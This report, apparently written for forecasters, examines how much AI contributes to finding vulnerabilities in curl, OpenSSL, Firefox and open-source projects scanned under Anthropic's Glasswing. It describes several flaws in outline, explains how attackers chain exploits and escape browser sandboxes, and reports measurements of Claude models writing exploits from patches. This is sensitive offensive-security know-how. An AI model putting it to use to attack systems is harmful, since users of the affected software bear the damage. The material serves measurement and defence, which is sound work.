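The number of reports to curl rose sharply in 2025, but most of the extra reports were worthless, so the count would have overstated AI's hacking ability. The share of reports accepted would have understated it, because that share fell while skilled people were starting to find real flaws with AI. Poor reports can also delay real ones by using up the time of the people who check them.

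Some poor reports include a proof of concept that doesn't run, or that crashes a program the reporter wrote instead of the software in question. A tracker that counts published proofs without running them would include both kinds. Stenberg now advises reporters to supply a script that the maintainers can run. AI has become good at writing these, but a working script is still not enough, because many of the newer ones combine curl's options in ways that no real user would.

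Reporters can also press for a CVE record for a flaw that the maintainers consider trivial. curl assigns its own CVE identifiers, but a reporter can appeal against its decisions. One did so in February 2026, after curl fixed a mistake in how it checked certificates for web addresses beginning with a dot but refused to give the mistake an identifier. The internet's naming system does not allow such addresses, so a victim would have to set one up on their own machine. Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts that MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times before agreeing with it in June.

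Stenberg does not say whether AI was used in that report, but anyone with an AI-written report could use the same procedure. The curl team considered dismissing all low-severity flaws but decided against it, because someone else in the CVE programme would then issue the identifiers. A smaller project that is not a CNA, or has nobody free to argue its case, would find it harder to keep doubtful records out of the catalogue.

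### The arrival of useful reports

In 2025, while poor reports were still arriving, Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible problems found with several AI tools. Stenberg called the findings "truly awesome" and quickly made 22 fixes. Willison (2025), in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, then counted 49 completed changes to curl that mentioned Rogers's data. Most fixed small bugs, though Stenberg thought one or two might be security flaws. Rogers and the people sending poor reports had access to similar technology, so much of the difference in quality probably came from how they used it.

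From March 2026, most reports to curl were good. According to the daily.dev summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports accepted returned to about 15 or 16 per cent that spring, although the volume had doubled again. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that by May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four or five times the 2024 rate. In the autumn he wrote that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, judging mainly by their language and length.

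The maintainers could not keep up, so they refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. The effect shows in the number of vulnerabilities fixed per release, which can be calculated from the running totals in Stenberg's posts, including *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

| curl release | Weeks since the last release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Fixed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.21.0, June 24 | 8 | 18 | 2.3 |
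| 8.22.0, early September | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 8.23.0, October 14 | 6 | 22 | 3.7 |

The weekly rate fell by more than half because the maintainers took a month off, not because AI had become worse at finding flaws. It then quadrupled, probably in part because some people had saved their finds until August.

### Flaws that an AI called confirmed

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Stenberg accepted an offer of access for curl but never received it, so someone who already had the model scanned the code for him. The resulting report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

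The maintainers accepted one of the five as a vulnerability and rated it low severity, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. In the report, "confirmed" meant only that the model had checked each finding by rereading the source code. The report also included about 20 bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms.

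Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was primarily marketing, since he saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier tools. But those tools, from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more CVEs, so the easier mistakes had been fixed before Mythos searched the code. Stenberg acknowledged this, and that the model might do better on other software. An engineer from Trail of Bits who spent a week on curl in June, apparently using OpenAI's models, had a similar result. The engineer listed 22 issues, and by the end of the following week curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

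In September, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported the most serious curl flaw in almost three years, which she found with the company's new OSS Scanner. Stenberg presumes that the scanner uses Anthropic's AI models. The flaw affects programs that use curl to upload data to a malicious server. If the server interrupts the upload in a particular way, curl frees the memory that describes the transfer but keeps a pointer to it. curl may then store data from the server in that memory and treat part of the data as the address of code to run. An attack would need an upload of roughly the right size and detailed knowledge of the victim's system, and would probably only cause a crash, so the maintainers rated the flaw high rather than critical.

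The May report found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl. It listed HTTP/2, the protocol involved in the September flaw, among the areas it covered. Unless the flaw entered the code after May, the first scan missed it. One scan of one project is therefore weak evidence of what a model cannot find.

OSS Scanner sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities on November 5. The maintainers accepted five, all as low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs, and the last was wrong in a way that meant its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The scanner had found real problems in 41 of the 45 cases, but most were wrongly reported as vulnerabilities. The scripts it supplied to reproduce the problems were better evidence that a bug existed than that it mattered for security.

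The 11 per cent acceptance rate is not directly comparable with earlier ones. curl had been raising its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it might have accepted more of these reports a year earlier.

### Did AI find all twelve OpenSSL flaws?

OpenSSL fixed twelve vulnerabilities on January 27, 2026. AISLE, the security company with the loose definition of "zero-day" described earlier, said its AI system had found all of them, and the claim spread through posts such as *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*. Most of the claim can be checked against the project's own *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026).

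OpenSSL does not mention AI, but its advisory and *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, its list of flaws for that version, together name AISLE employees as finders of all twelve. They also name Hamza, from Metadust, who independently reported one of the flaws about a month after AISLE. Four AISLE employees appear in the credits, and AISLE staff wrote or helped write the fixes for five flaws.

The claim that AI made the discoveries therefore depends on AISLE's own account. Its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, said in the company's announcement that AI had discovered all twelve and AISLE's researchers had validated them. According to the forum post, the system itself scans the code, analyses and triages what it finds, and builds exploits where needed. Fort's statement does not include how many false findings the researchers discarded, or how much work they did on the real ones. AISLE's claim is plausible,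 given its results in several OpenSSL releases, but "AI and AISLE's researchers found all twelve" would be a safer description.

OpenSSL rated one flaw high, one moderate and ten low. The high-severity flaw was in its handling of CMS, a format for signed and encrypted messages that secure email uses. OpenSSL copied a value used to start decryption from the message into a fixed amount of memory without checking the value's length. It did this before checking that the message was authentic, so an attacker needed no secret key. An oversized value could crash the program and might let the attacker run code, depending on the system's defences.

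Most of the low-severity flaws could cause a crash, but only in unusual circumstances. Several required a program to open a malicious PKCS#12 file. Files of this type normally hold their owner's private keys, and people seldom accept them from strangers. Another flaw made a command-line tool sign only the first 16 megabytes of a larger file without warning the user.

The forum post quotes a forecasting project that credited Google's Big Sleep and AISLE with finding "dozens of critical vulnerabilities" in Linux, curl, OpenSSL and SQLite. But OpenSSL's maintainers rated none of the twelve flaws there critical, and when Stenberg wrote about the matter in May 2026, curl's maintainers had rated every flaw found in the previous few years as low or medium.

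The count of twelve depends on the version of the advisory, because OpenSSL left out two of the flaws and had to send a corrected one.

### When two AI programmes find the same flaw

Two AI companies, AISLE and Anthropic, both reported a flaw that OpenSSL fixed on April 7, 2026. On certain processors, the flaw could make OpenSSL read up to 15 bytes too far while encrypting or decrypting data. AISLE reported it on January 6 and Anthropic on March 10. OpenSSL's list for April credits two AISLE employees and one from Anthropic with both the discovery and the fix. AISLE believes this was the first zero-day that both companies had found independently.

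OpenSSL took 91 days to publish a fix after AISLE's report, and Anthropic found the same flaw during that time. A criminal with a comparable system could have found it too. This flaw was minor, but the same could happen with a serious one.

Biologists use overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, catch a second group and see how many already have marks. If one search finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the same method puts the total at

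*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

OpenSSL's April release fixed seven flaws. OpenSSL credited AISLE staff with finding five of them and Anthropic with finding one, which AISLE had also found. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 5 × 1 / 1 = 5 flaws in total, fewer than the seven fixed. One overlap is too few for a reliable estimate. The method also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but two AI systems are likely to notice the same easy ones.

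During 2026, OpenSSL's advisories increasingly credited two finders with the same flaw, but it is rarely clear whether both used AI. In June, for example, Bhabani Sankar Das and Filipe Casal of Trail of Bits reported the same memory-corruption flaw 11 days apart, according to an advisory from OpenSSL (2026). The credits do not identify their tools.

### Measuring AI's share within one project

A forecasting question could ask what share of the vulnerabilities in one project AI will find. If *A* is the number that AI found and *T* is the total, the share is

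*S* = *A* / *T*

Measuring AI's share of the flaws found in one project has advantages over counting AI's finds across all software. Nobody can raise the share by scanning thousands of neglected programs, and the same maintainers judge everyone's reports. The share also stays the same if stricter standards rule out equal proportions of AI's finds and everyone else's. Suppose that AI found 12 of a project's 20 flaws, or 60 per cent. If stricter maintainers would reject half of AI's finds and half of the others, AI would have six of the remaining ten, which is still 60 per cent. If they would reject half of AI's finds but only a quarter of the others, its share would fall to six of 12, or 50 per cent. Something like this may be happening at curl, where the maintainers have become stricter about the far-fetched flaws that AI tends to report.

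A simple way to measure the share of OpenSSL flaws found with AI is to count those whose finders work for an organisation that is known for finding flaws with AI or has AI in its name.

| OpenSSL releases in 2026 | Flaws | Credited to such an organisation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| April 7 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| September 29 to November 17 | 21 | 2 | 10% |

The last row comes from OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* and covers only flaws that affect that version. AISLE shares the credit for one of the two flaws, and Das and someone from AntAISecurityLab share the credit for the other.

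It is very unlikely that AI's real contribution fell by nine tenths while almost everyone reporting flaws to curl was using it. More likely, AI spread from a few specialist companies to independent researchers, whose credits show only their names. Trail of Bits staff found three more of the 21 flaws, and counting those as AI finds would raise the share from 10 to 24 per cent. One flaw has no named finder. The credits don't rule out that every finder used AI, which would make the share 100 per cent.

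The share also varies a lot because the numbers are small. If AI had found one more of April's seven flaws, its share would have risen from 71 to 86 per cent, and one fewer would have lowered it to 57. The answer to a question about whether AI would find at least three quarters of the flaws could depend on how the maintainers classified a single bug.

The share also depends heavily on how hard each company looks, so it can change even when AI systems' abilities do not. If AISLE had ignored OpenSSL and nobody else had found the flaws it found, the April release would have covered only three flaws, one of them credited to Anthropic. AI's share would have been 33 per cent, not 71. In January, the only flaw left would have been the one that Hamza reported.

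Adding up a full year of releases would reduce the jumps but not recover the missing credits. A survey asking every credited finder about their tools would be better, if enough of them answered honestly. It would also need to ask whether the AI found the flaw or only helped write the report.

### What forecasters can use

The accepted flaws are in released code that nearly everyone uses, but most are too minor to help much in an attack. Counting only the high-severity ones would be more relevant, but there are too few to draw conclusions from. The January and autumn OpenSSL releases in the table each fixed one, and the autumn one is credited to Laurent Gaffie of secorizon.com with no mention of AI.

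The record is weakest on AI's role in finding flaws. curl's *vuln 7.77.0*, from the project's machine-readable list of flaws, has a field for the finder's name, and Stenberg invites reporters to say how they want to be credited. A finder can therefore advertise an AI tool or leave it out.

The maintainers have no AI product to sell, so they are more independent than the companies whose reports they judge. But they have reasons to prefer fewer CVEs. Stenberg argues that each one forces security teams around the world to act, and he and some colleagues sell support for curl. Still, curl publishes its discussions of accepted and rejected reports, so outsiders can check whether its decisions are fair.

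It would be hard to get a false report past either team. A company holding several unreported flaws could more easily manipulate the result, without lying, by choosing when to report them, since two or three reports can change the share for a whole release.

OpenSSL's lists have kept nearly the same format through 2026, which is a good reason to prefer them to curl's. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, and its maintainers close any sent to HackerOne as "informative" rather than valid. If a question counted curl's valid reports on HackerOne, the count would therefore collapse at the end of 2026, even if people were finding as many flaws as before. A question about AISLE has a similar problem because the company announced in October that it was joining the AI developer Cohere, and its researchers may soon be credited under another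 name.

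## Anthropic's disclosure ledger and the human share of the work

The credits in curl's and OpenSSL's lists seldom show whether a finder used AI, but every entry in Anthropic's public record began with one of its Claude models. The record comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026. About 50 organisations got early access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software, and Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

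The public record covers only the open-source scans. It has a dashboard of totals and a ledger with one line for each finding. Companies in Glasswing can fix flaws in their own products without adding anything to the record. The project as a whole had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

### From candidate to patch

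Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on November 2.

| Stage | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed by the firm | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's check | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported without a firm's check | 3,225 | 63.4% of all reports |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
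| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |
| Identifiers issued | 733 | Not a share of any stage |

A candidate is any distinct crash or theory about a flaw that Claude produces, before anyone checks it. Anthropic has hired six security firms to triage candidates. They try to reproduce each problem, judge whether it is real and how severe it is, and write a report for the maintainers. Of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers, 3,225 came straight from Anthropic without going through a firm, and some of those maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The share of confirmed findings that were reported therefore can't be calculated by dividing all 5,087 reports by the 6,009 confirmed findings, which would give 85 per cent.

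"Confirmed" means that a firm judged the bug to be real. It includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because they affect code that attackers can't normally reach, so the 94.2 per cent rate does not measure how many new, useful discoveries Claude made. The rate also does not apply to the 31,590 candidates that no firm has reviewed, because Anthropic prioritises findings of high or critical severity.

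Claude's severity ratings need similar care. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical and that people had since checked. They found 1,587 to be real and agreed that 1,094 of those (69 per cent) were high or critical. In a similar comparison on the November dashboard, the firms agreed on 1,373 of 1,430 findings (96 per cent). However, that comparison covers only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so some that the firms downgraded may be missing.

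Maintainers gave findings lower ratings than Claude did. In September, among findings that both had rated, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two categories and maintainers put 51.3 per cent there, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026).

The 733 identifiers comprise 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices that projects publish on GitHub. There are more identifiers than patches because one flaw can have both kinds, and a project can get an identifier before it releases a fix. The number of identifiers also differs from the number of flaws. Anthropic's public list names about 95 of the CVE records, and four findings on it have two each. One advisory for FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, covers three findings.

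### What a published hash proves

Anthropic uses a hash to show that it has found a flaw without helping attackers find it too. A hash is a string of characters that a public formula computes from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the document, or write a second document with the same hash.

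Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Anthropic writes down the finding in a standard layout, including the project, the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far.
2. It computes the document's hash with a formula called SHA-3-512, then lists the hash in the ledger with a date.
3. After reporting the flaw to the maintainers, it adds the status, the discovery date and the severity ratings.
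4. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and publishes the original document.
5. Anyone can then compute the document's hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

Suppose a hash appears on November 2, another company announces the same flaw in December, and Anthropic publishes its document in February. If the document's hash matches the one from November, Anthropic must have written that exact description by November 2, so it cannot have copied the other company's announcement.

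The hash does not prove when Claude found the flaw, because the discovery time in the document is Anthropic's own statement. The ledger's "date committed" also comes from the company's records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. An outsider can confirm only the day the hash first appeared in public, and needs a saved copy of the ledger to do so.

A matching hash also can't prove that the flaw is real or that an AI found it, since a person could have written the same document. The number of hashes is not a reliable count of flaws, because the hash of a worthless finding looks just like the hash of a serious one. Anthropic could in principle publish hashes of thousands of guesses and later reveal only the good ones. It limits this by never deleting a hash and by marking abandoned findings as withdrawn, so readers can see how many findings it has dropped, but not what a finding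 was if Anthropic dropped it before publishing the details.

### 217 fixes or 629

On November 9, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argued that Glasswing had overloaded maintainers for little benefit. Garrity, who wrote it, counted 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, and only 15 new fixes since early September.

Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the date Garrity used. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the 217 are the ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have since released a fix.

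Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, divides the ledger's 7,349 entries into 4,866 reported, 217 fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's 5,087 reports. Nearly all of the 412 missing patches must therefore be among the 4,866 entries that the ledger still marks only as reported, which Garrity treated as unfixed.

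Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing details under its 2026 policy, which probably explains part of the gap between the two counts. It can't explain all of it. In early September, the dashboard had 421 patches and the ledger had 202 entries marked "fixed". If the wait were the only cause, most of those 421 should have been marked "fixed" by November 2, more than 45 days later. The ledger had reached only 217 by then, while the dashboard's count had risen by 208. The ledger's "fixed" status seems to depend on how quickly Anthropic publishes its findings.

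The dashboard is the better guide to what maintainers have done, but outsiders can check less of it. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic relies on Claude to search for those patches. Claude could miss some or match a patch to the wrong flaw.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. Garrity's figures imply that maintainers fixed 0.6 per cent of Claude's findings. Using the dashboard's patch count raises this to 1.7 per cent, and counting only the flaws that Anthropic had reported raises it to 12.4 per cent. The last figure is the fairest to maintainers, because they can't fix flaws they don't know about.

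### Is human review the bottleneck?

Anthropic attributes the small numbers to people being unable to check findings as fast as its models produce them, and its figures support this. On October 8, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By November 2, there were almost 9,000 more candidates, but outside firms had still reviewed fewer than 6,400 in total.

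There are also delays after review. Firms had confirmed 4,147 findings that they had not passed on to maintainers. Some of these were already known or not worth fixing, but Anthropic says others are real bugs it lacks the capacity to report. In May, it also said that some maintainers were asking it to slow down.

Anthropic attributed the low number of patches in May to many reports being less than 90 days old, some patches being hard to detect, and maintainers being overloaded. The first reason now explains much less, because the 1,596 reports Anthropic had sent by May 22 were all more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from those reports, about 61 per cent of the reports would have had no known patch. The true share could be lower if many of them were duplicates.

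VulnCheck's complaint that Anthropic is shifting work to maintainers is therefore fair. Its doubts about the 94.2 per cent rate are less convincing. One of its examples is curl's rejection of most reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, but the rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and the scanner's reports are "fully model-generated, without human review or triage" (launch announcement, quoted in Cornelißen, *OSS Scanner*, 2026).

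VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates as evidence that other people found the flaws while Anthropic waited. In the ledger, "duplicate" means that two of Anthropic's own findings turned out to be the same bug. Flaws that outsiders already knew about usually go under "withdrawn", along with findings that have a new entry because Anthropic edited the details. The duplicates still count against Anthropic, since it had sent maintainers many of these bugs more than once. If candidates repeat as often as ledger entries do, the 37,966 candidates would contain about 29,400 different problems.

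### Gaps and corrections

Anthropic opened the ledger on May 22 and did not update it for about three months. Anthropic dates the next update to August 26, but Garrity wrote on September 8 that it had appeared within the past week. By June 9, ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without being published, according to *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026). Because Anthropic updates entries in large batches, the publication date listed for a finding may be wrong.

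In June, all 27 fixed findings in the ledger had CVE records, but only 14 of the entries included the CVE number. Anthropic had also left out CVE-2026-4747, the only CVE mentioned in its launch of Glasswing, although the November list includes it. In September, the separate CVE list had 70 records and the main ledger had 82, so the number of CVEs in "the ledger" on the same day depended on which list was counted.

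Some flaws never get an identifier. In February, before Glasswing, Anthropic announced more than 500 flaws and named three as examples. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, could find no CVE for any of them, and two of the fixes had not yet reached an official release.

In its November update, Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. This lowered the totals for all reports to maintainers, acknowledged reports, and reports that had skipped the outside firms. The last of these fell from nearly 5,000 in October to 3,225 on November 2. The correction improved the data, but a question about whether that total would reach 4,000 would have resolved positively in October and negatively on November 2.

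### Degrees of autonomy

All of the ledger's findings involve AI, but people did very different amounts of work on them. The scale below shows how much of the process an AI carried out, from a person using a chatbot to a system that works alone.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers questions or drafts the report | Find and demonstrate the flaw |
| 2 | Points out suspicious code | Choose the target, work out which suggestions are real and demonstrate the flaw |
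| 3 | Finds and demonstrates the flaw | Choose the target, check the result and report it |
| 4 | Finds the flaw and writes the report that maintainers receive | Choose the target |
| 5 | Chooses targets, finds flaws and files reports | Build and start the system |

The 1,862 findings that went through outside firms belong at level 3. OSS Scanner's reports are at level 4, because maintainers choose to enrol their projects and then receive whatever the model writes. Most of the 3,225 direct reports also seem to belong at level 4, although Anthropic's staff may have looked at some of them. Nothing in the ledger is clearly at level 5.

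XBOW doesn't fit a single level of the scale. Its software chose websites with some human help, which is close to level 5, but its staff read every report before submission, as at level 3. It is therefore better to ask separately who chose the target, found the flaw, demonstrated it, checked it and sent the report.

### "80% Claude"

A flaw in Apache ActiveMQ Classic, which passes messages between other programs, is a useful test of the scale because its finder described how he worked. In *10 Minutes with Claude*, a post for the security company Horizon3.ai, Sunkavally (2026) called the discovery "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human".

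ActiveMQ's web interface for administrators includes a command for connecting one copy of the program to another. An attacker could give this command a specially written address that made ActiveMQ create a new copy of itself with settings loaded from the attacker's server. Those settings could contain instructions to run on the victim's machine. The attacker normally needed a password, but many installations still used the default one, and a separate flaw removed the need for a password in some versions.

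The flaw had been in ActiveMQ for 13 years. Each feature involved worked as intended, but combining them was dangerous. Sunkavally gave Claude a couple of basic prompts and set up a copy of ActiveMQ for it to test its ideas on. Claude did in ten minutes what he thought would probably have taken him a week.

This is level 3. Sunkavally chose the program, supplied the test machine, decided the result was worth reporting and sent it to Apache. He also filtered Claude's other finds, many of which he considered too minor to report. He often starts with a prompt that lists the types of flaw to look for and asks Claude to study a project's past vulnerabilities, so some of his expertise is in the instructions.

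The 80 per cent figure is an informal judgement, and other ways of measuring the work would give very different numbers. If Sunkavally had spent two hours preparing the test and writing the report, Claude would have accounted for 10 of 130 minutes, or 8 per cent. Claude's share of the search for the flaw alone might be close to 100 per cent. A question that required AI to have done "most of the work" could therefore be answered yes or no depending on the measure, even though nobody disputes what happened.

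The evidence for Claude's role is Sunkavally's own post, which VulnCheck later quoted when it noted that attackers had started using the flaw (Garrity (2026), in *The First CVE Wave*). Anthropic's ledger covers only what Anthropic itself finds with Claude, so its totals exclude this flaw and any others that people outside the company find with the same model.

### How the threshold changes the count

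Suppose that a question asked how many flaws "AI found" in open-source software, with Anthropic's dashboard of November 2 as the resolution source.

| Added requirement | Count |
|---|---|
| Anthropic reported the finding to maintainers | 5,087 |
| It did so without an outside firm's check | 3,225 |
| It did so after an outside firm confirmed the flaw | 1,862 |
| The maintainers have released a fix | 629 |
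| The AI also chose the target | None identified |

With a threshold of 2,000, the first two wordings would give "yes" and the others "no". Requiring more autonomy also leaves the findings with the weakest evidence, because nobody outside Anthropic had checked them before the maintainers saw them. A better question would require the AI to find and demonstrate the flaw without help, and let the maintainers decide later whether it was real. People could still check the report before sending it, as long as they didn't help find the flaw.

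The same problem affects CVE credits. In April, VulnCheck found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic. Only 40 credited Anthropic's researchers and just one named Glasswing, according to a summary on daily.dev (2026). By November, VulnCheck attributed 442 CVE records to Anthropic, nearly twice the dashboard's 230. VulnCheck searches CVE records, GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and the ledger, so its count can include flaws outside the open-source programme.

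### The ledger as a resolution source

The ledger is most useful for identifying AI's part in a discovery. Each discovery it lists started with Claude, and a severity rating from an outside firm shows that people there reviewed it. Readers can separate the checked findings from the unchecked ones, which they can't do with OpenSSL's credits. They still have to take Anthropic's word for what its staff contributed before the outside review.

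The ledger is much less useful for tracking attackers. As with Big Sleep, the number of finds depends on how much code the company scans, and the number of patches depends on how much time maintainers have. Three projects, the encryption library wolfSSL, FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice, account for 37 of the roughly 95 published CVE records. Like Big Sleep's finds, the ledger suggests a minimum for what an attacker with a comparable model could find. It doesn't show how many of those flaws attackers could use in a real attack, or whether attackers are getting better at exploiting them.

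Anthropic sells the model that finds the flaws, pays the firms that check them and decides what to publish. But it has published several unflattering figures and explained its November corrections. Its critics also have commercial interests, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Cornelißen runs a smaller AI service that searches open-source projects for flaws.

Anthropic could easily raise most of these totals, but an outsider would find it hard. Anthropic could send thousands of waiting candidate vulnerabilities to maintainers who had agreed to receive them, and the number of reports would jump within a day. Patches are harder to manipulate because maintainers have to write or accept them, though Anthropic still decides which ones to count.

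A forecaster can guard against some later changes by saving the dashboard and the checksum that Anthropic publishes with each dated version. Whoever writes the forecasting question should name one total, such as "patched upstream", specify whether later corrections count, and allow for a long gap between updates.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the usual deadline for publishing details from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports sent on January 1, 2027. It also shortens the usual wait after a patch to 30 days. The number of "fixed" entries in the ledger could therefore rise faster in 2027 even if maintainers fix flaws no faster than before.

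## Firefox and the step from a found flaw to a working exploit

Anthropic's ledger doesn't show how many of the flaws it lists could be used by an attacker. The evidence is better for Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, because Anthropic asked successive Claude models to find flaws in it and then to write exploits. In February 2026, Claude found flaws far more easily than it exploited them. By June, a newer model was turning more than half of its Firefox crashes into exploits.

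### From a crash to control of a machine

A crash shows only that a program has mishandled its memory. To take control, an attacker must choose what ends up in the damaged memory and get the program to act on it. Modern operating systems load programs at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite a pointer doesn't know where to aim it and often needs a second flaw that reveals an address. Other protections stop a program from jumping to places its developers never intended.

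Browsers run each website's code in a sandbox, a separate process with few permissions. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that an exploit for a flaw in the JavaScript engine gives an attacker control of that process only. Real attackers generally have to chain several exploits, using one to take over the process, another to escape the sandbox and sometimes more to get past the operating system.

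When an attack has to chain several flaws together, steady progress on single flaws can produce a sudden jump in complete attacks. Suppose an attack needs three flaws and an AI system has a 30 per cent chance of exploiting each. If the chances are independent, it completes the chain 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the chance for each flaw doubles to 60 per cent, it completes the chain 21.6 per cent of the time, eight times as often.

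An exploit also has to be reliable, since an attacker may get only one try. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that almost always works for one old Chrome flaw, whose public exploits depended on luck.

Some defences work against AI. Hackers used to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with the template objects that JavaScript uses to build others, so Mozilla locked those objects. Its engineers later found that the AI models had tried the same method many times and that the lock had stopped them.

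### What the figure of 271 counts

In February, Anthropic's researchers spent two weeks searching Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. They sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22 described vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had reported that would read and write a file on the target machine. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only because the researchers had removed some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox.

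In April, Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) uses the loose meaning of "zero-day" in its headline.

The figure is Mozilla's own count, and outsiders can't reproduce it from the CVE catalogue because Mozilla groups the flaws that its own staff and tools find into a few shared records. For Firefox 150, three records covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 also includes bugs that Mozilla found in other ways. Counting CVE records to resolve a forecasting question would therefore have given three finds at most.

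Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The low ones, such as a safe crash, are far from harming users. Mythos Preview also found roughly 37 other security bugs that Mozilla fixed that month, so 271 understates its total. Mozilla fixed 423 in all, up from a usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

Better models explain only part of the rise from 22 to 271. Mozilla had built its own system for running many AI agents at once, tuned it with the engineers who received the reports, and already used it with Opus 4.6 to find many flaws.

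Nobody knows how many of the 271 flaws an attacker could have used. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to find out. It rates a flaw "high" when a testing tool detects certain memory errors, and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it. It reserves "critical" for equally serious flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to use. Whether AI finds a "critical" flaw in Firefox therefore depends on whether the flaw leaks or is used in an attack, because a flaw that AI finds and Mozilla quietly fixes is rated no higher than "high".

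Anthropic also reported a much better exploit result for Mythos Preview in April. According to the website State of AI, the model produced 181 working exploits in several hundred attempts on Firefox flaws, compared with almost none for Opus 4.6. The 181 counts successful attempts, so ten exploits for one flaw count as ten. Dividing it by the 271 flaws the model found would not give the share it could exploit, because the two numbers come from different exercises.

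### Writing exploits from patches

Attackers can compare the versions of a program before and after a patch, work out the flaw and attack machines that have not installed the update. To measure how much AI speeds this up, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Claude models recent patches and asked for exploits. The patches largely removed the task of discovery, so the study isolates the step from flaw to exploit better than the Firefox search did.

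The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested models on 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine. They gave each model the code change, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access and three attempts at each flaw. A crash counted only if it happened in the old copy and not the new one. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code should not be able to reach.

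The other test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled program, a rough reconstruction of its code, and Microsoft's short notice about each flaw. The models started with an ordinary user account and had to gain full control of the machine.

| Model | Firefox crashes (18 flaws) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (21 flaws) | Windows exploits |
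|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Mythos Preview caused 32 crashes and Opus 4.8 caused 26, but Mythos Preview wrote eight times as many exploits. Counting only crashes would therefore miss most of the difference between the models.

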